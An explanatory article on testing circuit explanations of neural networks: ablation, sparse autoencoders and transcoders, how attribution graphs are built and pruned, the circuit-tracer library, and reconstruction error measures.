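# Testing circuit explanations of neural networks by perturbation and reconstruction

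## What a circuit explanation claims and what would make it correct

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. The explanation is usually a circuit, which is a set of those parts and the influences between them that a researcher proposes as the source of one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, because training produces a very large set of numbers with no explanation of what they do. The hypothesis can be wrong in several ways, and a test that catches one kind of error may miss another.

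The idea took its present form in work on image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied a vision network called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and traced, for example, how units that respond to wheels and windows feed a unit that responds to cars. They argued that claims about circuits can be refuted, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. For one family of units, which respond to curves, they also set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the mechanism, and got units that behaved much like the originals. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended this work to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, starting with toy versions of at most two layers.

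### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. Inside the model each token position has a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and it changes from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both work in the same manner: they compute something from the current vector and add the result back to it. After n layers the vector is therefore a plain sum,

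hₙ = h₀ + (attn₁ + mlp₁) + … + (attnₙ + mlpₙ),

where h₀ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the components. A final matrix turns hₙ into logits. (The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each component, which for a fixed input comes close to multiplication by a constant.)

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one component adds stays there for all later components unless something removes it. A component in layer 20 can therefore take input directly from a component in layer 3. Multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later component's input weights gives the strength of that connection, which makes it reasonable to draw an arrow between components many layers apart.

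An MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector of the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position up to and including the current one, then applies the softmax function to turn these products into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine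 where information comes from (the QK circuit), while the values and output matrix determine what the head copies (the OV circuit). A researcher can study either circuit while holding the other fixed.

The induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models, is about the simplest useful circuit in a language model. It consists of two attention heads in sequence. Suppose a text has contained the tokens A B and has now reached A again. The earlier head has added information about the previous token to each position, so the position of B contains the information that A came before it. At the second A, the later head forms a query that matches this information, attends to B, and raises the logit of B.

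### From neurons to features

Whole heads and whole MLPs are coarse units, and in a large model each performs many unrelated functions. Neurons are a finer unit, and many neurons in vision networks respond to one recognizable thing. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no visual property. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to explaining circuits because the ambiguity multiplies along connections. A link between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible links, which researchers cannot consider individually.

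The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It could do this by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Concepts packed this way interfere with each other somewhat, which does little harm if they seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues saw something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer had a clean car detector and the next spread the car signal over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The residual stream in transformers should be even more crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by about 100 to one.

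Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They add that methods designed to undo superposition can return tidy-looking units even where there was no superposition.

Those methods come from sparse dictionary learning. If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at any moment, then it may be possible to recover the directions from a large collection of recorded activations. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector x as

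x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

The v's are fixed directions, the f's are strengths that depend on the input, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalizes both a large ε and large strengths, so most of the f's are zero on any given input. The dictionary has many more directions than x has dimensions, 64 times as many in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and researchers usually label it after looking at the texts on which it is most active. Crowdworkers in the same study rated features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

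The meaning of "feature" has changed. Olah and colleagues used it for a direction in the network itself, often a single neuron. In dictionary-based work, a feature is a unit of a substitute model that researchers have fitted to the network, and its label is a human guess about that unit. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role. The same doubt applies to transcoders, which imitate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing a single activation, and to the attribution graphs that researchers build from transcoder features.

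### What counts as a circuit

Everything a network computes on an input can be represented as a graph whose nodes are intermediate quantities, with an edge wherever one quantity is used to compute another. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, together with the claim that it produces a given behaviour. The choice of nodes varies widely. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Marks and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features and keep the error terms ε as separate nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoder features, so its graphs are subgraphs of a substitute model and need a further argument to connect them to the original network.

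Circuit explanations also vary in scope. Some are meant to cover a task, which in practice means a dataset of similar sentences, and the researcher averages each part's importance over that dataset. Others cover a single prompt, and these can be entirely correct for that prompt but explain poorly how the model handles a paraphrase of it.

### Sufficient, necessary, and computed the same way

A researcher who presents a circuit may be claiming that its parts are sufficient for the behaviour, that they are necessary for it, or that the network produces the behaviour through the steps the circuit describes. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

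Sufficiency means that the circuit still produces the behaviour with the rest of the network switched off. In the induction example, the two heads should still complete repeated text with every other head disabled. Necessity means that the behaviour disappears, or at least degrades, when the circuit itself is off. Wang and colleagues describe a toy network that runs two identical, separate sub-circuits and combines their results with an OR. Each sub-circuit is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who has found only one will see it pass a sufficiency test perfectly despite having missed half of the mechanism.

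Showing that a part of a network is necessary for a behaviour may reveal little about that behaviour in particular. If all of the network's computation passes through that part, removing it destroys every behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the result with the effect of removing randomly chosen parts of the same total size, and checking how removing the circuit affects behaviours it is not supposed to explain. The entire network is both sufficient and necessary for anything it does, so a circuit explains something only if it leaves most of the network out. This is why Wang and colleagues also require minimality, meaning that the circuit should contain no parts irrelevant to the task. Barez and colleagues write that real circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they attribute this largely to distributed representations and redundant pathways.

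The claim about steps is the most demanding, and probably the one most readers take away from a circuit diagram. Two programs can return the same outputs while taking different steps. To sort a list of numbers, selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then repeats this on the rest of the list. Merge sort puts short stretches of the list in order and then merges them. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, both return 1, 2, 5, 8, and they agree on every other list as well, so comparing their outputs cannot show which program is which.

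Both programs return the same sorted version of that list, but they return different lists if we pause each one halfway and change the first number to 9. Selection sort has reached 1, 2, 8, 5 by then and never revisits the places it has filled, so it ends with 9, 2, 5, 8. Merge sort has reached the ordered pairs 2, 5 and 1, 8, so after the change it merges 9, 5 with 1, 8 and ends with 1, 8, 9, 5.

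Different mechanisms in a network can also produce the same outputs. On text that repeats at a fixed interval, a head that always attends the same number of positions back would make the same predictions as the induction circuit. To tell them apart, one could overwrite the mark that records which token came before B. An induction head should then stop attending to B, while a fixed-distance head should still attend to it. Ameisen and colleagues build a substitute for the network on a given prompt that matches its activations and outputs exactly, by construction. They say that this does not guarantee that the two use the same mechanisms, so they perturb both and compare the responses.

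Agreement under perturbation is good evidence but not proof, since two mechanisms might behave differently only under a change that nobody tried. The claim also needs a stated level of detail. Two versions of merge sort in different programming languages take the same steps at the level of the algorithm but quite different steps at the level of machine instructions. Similarly, a circuit whose nodes are whole attention heads can be correct at that level without explaining how each head computes its output.

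### Ablation, and two words with two meanings each

Ablation switches off part of a network by overwriting its activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, an arbitrary value that can disrupt later components if they rely on the part's usual output. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on a different input, often one that differs from the original only in the detail under study.

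Researchers mostly judge circuits by their "faithfulness" and "completeness", but each term has one meaning in work on ablation and another in work on attribution graphs.

Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model when everything outside the circuit is turned off. This is called ablation faithfulness, and it measures sufficiency. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely a substitute model's responses to perturbation match those of the underlying model, the original network being explained. This bears on the claim about steps. A circuit could do very well on the first measure and badly on the second. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses "faithfulness" in a third sense, to mean the agreement between the importance scores a method gives to parts and the measured effects of intervening on those parts.

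Ablation completeness is the extent to which the circuit contains everything that produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues test it by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, which should still behave alike afterwards. The circuit in the OR example fails this test, because removing the sub-circuit that the researcher found leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model still has a second sub-circuit that produces the behaviour. Marks and colleagues use a simpler version, in which they ablate only the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour the rest of the model can still produce.

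The graph completeness score is computed on attribution graphs and does not use ablation. These graphs contain error nodes, which represent the part of an activation that the substitute failed to reconstruct. The score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that does not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. It therefore measures how much of the graph's computation runs through features, but it can be high even if those features do not correspond to the network's own steps.

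## How an attribution graph is built from interpretable substitutes

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one next token on one prompt. To build one, researchers need a version of the model in which they can calculate one feature's influence on another as a single number. Attention heads nearly allow this once the attention weights are fixed, because they then only average vectors and multiply them by matrices. MLPs do not, so researchers replace them first.

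### Why the substitute is a transcoder

One could try to build a feature circuit from sparse autoencoders alone, by training one on the activations before an MLP and another on the activations after it. But the MLP would still lie between the two sets of features. A sparse autoencoder feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so following one feature through the MLP can mean tracking an unmanageable number of neurons.

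Gradients offer a way around this, but only for one input at a time, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain. Let z be the activation of a feature before the MLP, z′ the activation of a feature after it, and y the output of the MLP. The usual estimate of how much z contributes to z′ is

z · (∂z′/∂y) · (∂y/∂z).

The last factor is the slope of the MLP, which changes between inputs because different inputs activate different neurons. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames have this effect in other sentences.

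A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the whole MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to that activation. Training minimizes

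‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the second term is the sum of the activations and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A sparse autoencoder has the same form and differs only in its target, since it reconstructs its own input.

The different target removes the obstacle, because each feature now contains its own nonlinearity and nothing nonlinear remains between one feature's decoder and a later feature's encoder (normalization aside). At a single token position, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is

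zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ),

the activation of i times the dot product of i's decoder vector with j's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on weights and is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues use the same trick on the token embeddings, to see which tokens would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames, and they got this list without running the model on any text.

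Transcoder features are of little use unless people can interpret them. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged each feature without knowing its source. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, and no pattern in one transcoder feature and four autoencoder features. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret.

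Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar design at about the same time in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They combined sparse autoencoders with transcoders to obtain a graph that is strictly linear through both the MLPs and the OV circuits of attention. In both cases, the linearity is a property of the substitute, and the underlying model still computes with its own neurons.

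### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues extended the design so that a feature can write to many layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for an 18-layer research model, which they call 18L, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Each feature belongs to a layer ℓ and takes its input from the residual stream there. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream and a(ℓ) for the activations of that layer's features,

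a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)).

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

A feature at layer 3 therefore has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for layer 3, layer 4 and so on up to the last layer. All features train together, with a loss that has two parts:

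L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ))

Here y(ℓ) is the true MLP output, W_dec,i(ℓ) is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function starts at zero and levels off at one, so each strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, making the penalty roughly proportional to the number of active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

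The largest CLTs had 10 million features for 18L and 30 million for Haiku, with roughly a hundred active at each token position. Training them takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 (a data-centre GPU), and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The extra decoders account for part of this. For a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features.

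The extra decoders make graphs shorter. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so later layers must keep amplifying a piece of information for it to stay noticeable. PLTs represent this as a chain of near-identical features, one per layer, while a CLT can represent it as one feature that writes to all of those layers. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length from token to output of 2.3 for the CLT graph and 3.7 for the PLT graph on a prompt that asks for an analogy between countries and capitals. Merging steps makes a graph easier to read but gives the CLT a different causal structure from the model it imitates.

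Researchers can instead use PLTs, or even the model's own neurons, without changing the rest of the procedure.

### From a replacement model to an exact match on one prompt

Building a replacement model from a trained CLT takes little extra work. The replacement model runs like the underlying model, including its attention, except at the MLPs. At each layer, the CLT computes its feature activations from the MLP's input. The replacement model then overwrites the MLP's output with the sum of everything that features in this and earlier layers write to this layer.

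The result is a complete language model that can process any prompt, but it often gives a different answer from the original model. Each layer's reconstruction is slightly wrong, so the next layer's features receive an input unlike those the CLT was trained on, and errors can compound. A graph of this model might explain an output that the original model never gave.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They first run the underlying model on the prompt and record what happens. Ameisen and colleagues then take the replacement model and make two adjustments:

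- They fix the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the values they had in the underlying model's run.
- At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, as a constant.

These changes make the match exact. Both models start with the same embeddings. If their residual streams are the same entering a layer, the attention heads produce the same output, because they average the same values with the same weights. The features then receive the same input as when the researchers measured the errors, so the reconstruction plus the stored error equals the true MLP output. The residual streams are therefore also the same leaving the layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

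This argument holds even if the CLT is poor. If its features never activated, the stored errors would contain the whole output of every MLP, and the match would still be exact. But the graph would have no features and would explain almost nothing. The exact match therefore doesn't measure how much of the output the graph explains through features.

The match also holds only for the original prompt with its activations unchanged. If a researcher changes an activation, the real MLPs respond fully to the change, but the stored errors and frozen normalization stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away.

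### Nodes and edges

With attention and normalization fixed, the only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is the threshold inside each feature. Everything between features consists of sums and fixed multiplications. The graph has four types of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position
- error nodes, one for the stored error at each layer and position
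- output nodes, for the most probable next tokens

Ameisen and colleagues include enough output nodes to cover 95 per cent of the model's output probability, up to a maximum of ten nodes. In their cases, fewer than three are usually enough. Edges run from embeddings, features and errors to features and outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the CLT doesn't explain where the errors come from.

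The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the total strength of the linear paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. In full,

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t.

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t takes its input. The vector d_s(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. J is a matrix of derivatives that relates a change in the residual stream at the source's position to the resulting change at the target's position, with attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs held constant.

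J can be understood as a sum over paths. At each layer, a signal can stay unchanged at its position in the residual stream or pass through an attention head to a later position. A head multiplies the signal by its OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. For example, if the last token attends to an earlier one with weight 0.6, the head contributes 0.6 times its OV matrix to the path. The edge weight adds up all such paths, so a graph can represent information moving between tokens without containing any explanation of why the head attended there.

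Adding up a feature's incoming edges gives its preactivation, which is its value before the threshold is applied. For an active feature, this is also its activation. A single backward pass, which starts at a node and works back through the model with the nonlinear parts held constant, gives all the edges into that node. These edges are the direct effects of every earlier node on the target, and they are exact for the local replacement model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast this method with earlier work that set active features to zero one at a time and reran the model for each.

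Some of these connections don't depend on the prompt. If source and target are at the same position and no attention is involved, w(s→t) is a fixed number, as in the method of Dunefsky and colleagues. It would be useful to read these numbers as a wiring diagram for all inputs, but Ameisen and colleagues found this difficult because of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. For a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens and found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active at the same time.

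Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together removed much of this noise. For a source i and a target j, the weighted connection is w(i→j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ], where E is the average over many texts. But a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active with it, so this weighting hides inhibition. Most graphs in this line of work therefore describe single prompts.

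### A constructed graph

The following invented example has one token, two features (F1 and F2), one output, and an error node for each feature and for the output (E1, E2 and E3).

| Target | Source | Edge weight | Absolute share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | token | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| F1 | E1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| F2 | F1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| F2 | E2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| output | F2 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
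| output | F1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| output | E3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The edges into each node add up to its value. F1 has activation 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, F2 has activation 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the output has the value 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.0. Dividing an edge by its source's activation gives the connection strength. For example, the edge from F1 to F2 is 1.5 and F1's activation is 2.0, so w is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75.

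The last column divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. The edges into F2 have absolute values of 1.5 and 0.5, so F1's share of the input to F2 is 0.75 and E2's is 0.25. These shares are the starting point for deciding which nodes matter.

### Influence and pruning

An unpruned graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The direct edges into the output are a poor guide to which nodes to keep, because a node may act mainly through other nodes. In the constructed graph, F1 directly supplies only 0.30 of the output's input, but it is also the main input to F2.

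Ameisen and colleagues count indirect effects with a matrix. Let A now be the table of absolute shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The entries of A are the paths of one step, those of A² add up all paths of two steps, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

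where I is the identity matrix. The shortcut on the right works because the graph has no loops. The powers of A eventually become zero, so the sum is finite, and multiplying I + A + A² + … by (I − A) cancels everything except I.

For the constructed graph, the row of B that belongs to the output comes out as follows:

- F2 has influence 0.60, all of it direct.
- F1 has 0.30 directly and 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 through F2, so 0.75 in all.
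- The token has 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, since it acts only through F1.
- E1 has 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, E2 has 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, and E3 has 0.10.

F1 is the most influential node, although F2 has the larger direct edge. All paths begin at the token or one of the three error nodes, and the influences of these four nodes add up to one. The token accounts for 60 per cent of the influence on the output, which is this graph's replacement score, and the error nodes account for the other 40 per cent. When a graph has several output nodes, each node's influence is an average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

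E2 lowers the activation of F2, but because the calculation uses absolute values, E2's influence of 0.15 is the same as if it had raised the activation by the same amount. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. On the constructed graph, this would remove E2, make F1 the only input to F2, and raise the token's influence from 0.60 to 0.72, without changing the computation the graph describes.

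Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, 80 per cent by default. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share by the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that make up 98 per cent of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose both thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size. The percentages are only roughly shares of behaviour explained, because a path counts once for every node it passes through. In the constructed graph, the six influences add up to 2.35. A threshold of 85 per cent would keep F1, F2 and the token, which account for 1.95 of that total, and remove all three error nodes.

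That small graph would then look complete, with every arrow starting at the token, although 40 per cent of the influence came from errors. To avoid flattering a graph in this way, Ameisen and colleagues treat pruned nodes as errors when they score it. They give figures for 18L on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should continue with "SG":

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
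|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to the default removes about three quarters of the nodes and lowers the score by 0.17. In the graphs studied, default pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Pruned graphs for longer prompts can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

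### Labels and supernodes

Up to this point the procedure is mechanical, apart from the choice of thresholds, but people have to decide what the nodes mean. They look at texts on which a feature is strongly active and at the tokens it promotes. Features in early layers often respond to one word or a few related words. Features in late layers often promote particular next tokens, so they get labels such as "say 'dag'". Middle-layer features are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable.

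Human labels can also be wrong. The same researchers had labelled several features in Haiku's addition circuits by looking at example texts, and found their mistakes by plotting exactly which sums activate each feature. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They note that such mistakes must be harder to avoid for features with vaguer subjects.

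Even a well-labelled graph usually has many features that seem to have the same role. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "Digital", each to different capitalizations and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Researchers group such features into a supernode and draw it as one box.

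The need for supernodes suggests that features are often narrower than the concepts people want to describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Individual features also became less general as the CLT grew.

The arrow between two supernodes is calculated by summing the normalized edges from all members of the source group to each member of the target group, then averaging over the target's members. The average gives more weight to members that get more of their input from outside their own group. If F1 and F2 were grouped in the constructed graph, the arrow from the group to the output would be 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. F1 gets all of its input from outside the group and F2 gets only 0.25 of its input from outside, so the arrow from the token to the group would be (1 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0) / 1.25 = 0.64. The edge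 from F1 to F2 would no longer be shown.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features into supernodes automatically by clustering them on their decoder vectors or connections, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed. They chose groups by hand according to the claim they wanted to illustrate. For example, in a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the supernode for his name includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on him. Including this feature is defensible because it responds to his name on this prompt, but another researcher might have left it out and drawn a somewhat different diagram.

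### The acronym graph

18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" (probability 0.992). The tokenizer uses a special token for capitals, so the model has to produce the single token "dag" after a capitals marker and an "n". The group's name is made up, so the model has presumably not memorized the acronym.

The graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features active on each word have edges to features at the final position that promote the word's first letter in its place in the acronym. These are "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G", where the underscore stands for other letters. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt, and features there amplify it. The letter features feed "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score of the output. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the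 output through attention heads alone. Other features respond to being inside an acronym or to an N at the start of one, and these make the model more likely to continue the acronym.

In the edge list for one "say DA_" feature, the largest single input is a "digital" feature from layer 1, with weight 0.098. The three features in the "Digital" supernode together contribute 0.160 and four "Analytics" features contribute 0.251, which is consistent with the simplified diagram. But the third-largest input, at 0.071, is an error node at layer 12, and error nodes at layers 13 and 14 add another 0.053. A noticeable part of the feature's input therefore comes from something the CLT failed to capture, and the simplified diagram doesn't show it.

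"National" has very little influence in the graph, although a person would need the word to know that the N is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affects the output mainly by changing where the model attends. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot show that effect.

The published diagrams are also much smaller than the pruned graphs behind them. The researchers select the parts they find most interesting and often leave out dull but necessary ones, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure how much of the output these selections explain on their own, so the completeness scores apply only to the pruned graphs.

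### The circuit-tracer library

Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L are not open to outside researchers, who therefore needed an implementation for open models to check the method. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote one, called circuit-tracer, as participants in its fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Given a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, the library computes the attribution graph, prunes it, and opens it in an interactive viewer where users can label and group features. It also lets users test a graph's predictions by setting features to chosen values and running the model again.

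The library does not train transcoders, so what people can study depends on which sets exist. As of May 2026, PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page (PyPI is the public index of Python software) listed the following for version 0.5.0:

| Model | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | per-layer |
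| GPT-OSS | 20B | cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | per-layer |

Most of the larger models therefore have only PLTs, and graphs built from PLTs tend to have longer paths. Gemma 3 also requires a slower, experimental version of the library's internals. The default pruning thresholds are 80 and 98 per cent, the same values Ameisen and colleagues used.

Hanna and colleagues note that a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them as needed. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. People without such a GPU can make graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, made by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, that also include nodes for attention.

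Graphs made with early versions of the library may need recomputing because of a bug that Decode Research, the group that runs Neuronpedia, reports in the notes for release 0.3.1. The bug affected skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output alongside the features. The library left this path out when it calculated the errors, which made error nodes and their outgoing edges too large in some graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3.

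## Reconstruction tests and the error that remains

The local replacement model matches the underlying model even if its transcoders are poor, because the stored errors make up the difference. To learn how much the transcoders explain, researchers can leave the errors out and check whether the model still gives the same output. They can also measure the errors at each layer, or keep the errors in and calculate how much of the influence in an attribution graph comes from them. These tests run from strict to lenient, and the same transcoders can do badly on one and well on another.

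### Running the replacement model on its own

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP output in 18L, an 18-layer language model, with the reconstruction from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), then checked whether the model's most probable next token stayed the same. It did on 50 per cent of prompts with their largest CLT, and on fewer with smaller ones. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) did worse than CLTs.

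The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues sampled them at random but kept only those where 18L predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This limit removes what they call "boring" tokens and probably makes the test harder. Moderate errors are unlikely to change the model's top prediction if it has a probability of 95 per cent, but they may if it has 35 per cent and another token is close behind. The 50 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often the replacement model would agree with 18L on ordinary text.

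Agreement on the top token is also a coarse measure. The replacement model could give the same top token a very different probability, or it could rank another token slightly higher while otherwise matching the original distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a finer measure, because it compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens and is zero only if those probabilities are identical.

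The test is hard to pass, whichever measure is used, because errors compound from layer to layer. A failure doesn't show which layer caused it, or that the rest of the explanation is wrong.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran a test of this kind on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. They replaced 32 MLPs at once, with no error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical. This result is hard to compare with the 50 per cent figure, even though it sounds much better, because an image can change in many small ways and still look the same, while a next token has to match exactly.

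### Error at each layer

An easier test gives the transcoder the true input at every layer, so errors cannot build up. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the MLP's output. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a substitute that always returns the average output.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of about 11.5 per cent for their largest CLT on 18L, with an average of 88 features active per token. For their largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7 per cent, with an average of 235 active features. The error has to be judged together with the number of active features, because a dictionary that can use more features can generally reconstruct better. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active features in the low hundreds, trading some accuracy for graphs that were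 interpretable in early trials.

The same CLT changed the top token on half of the test prompts, even though its error was only 11.5 per cent. One reason is that errors can accumulate across the 17 layers of 18L that have MLPs. Another is that the measure gives equal weight to errors of the same size, although some directions in an MLP's output affect the next token far more than others.

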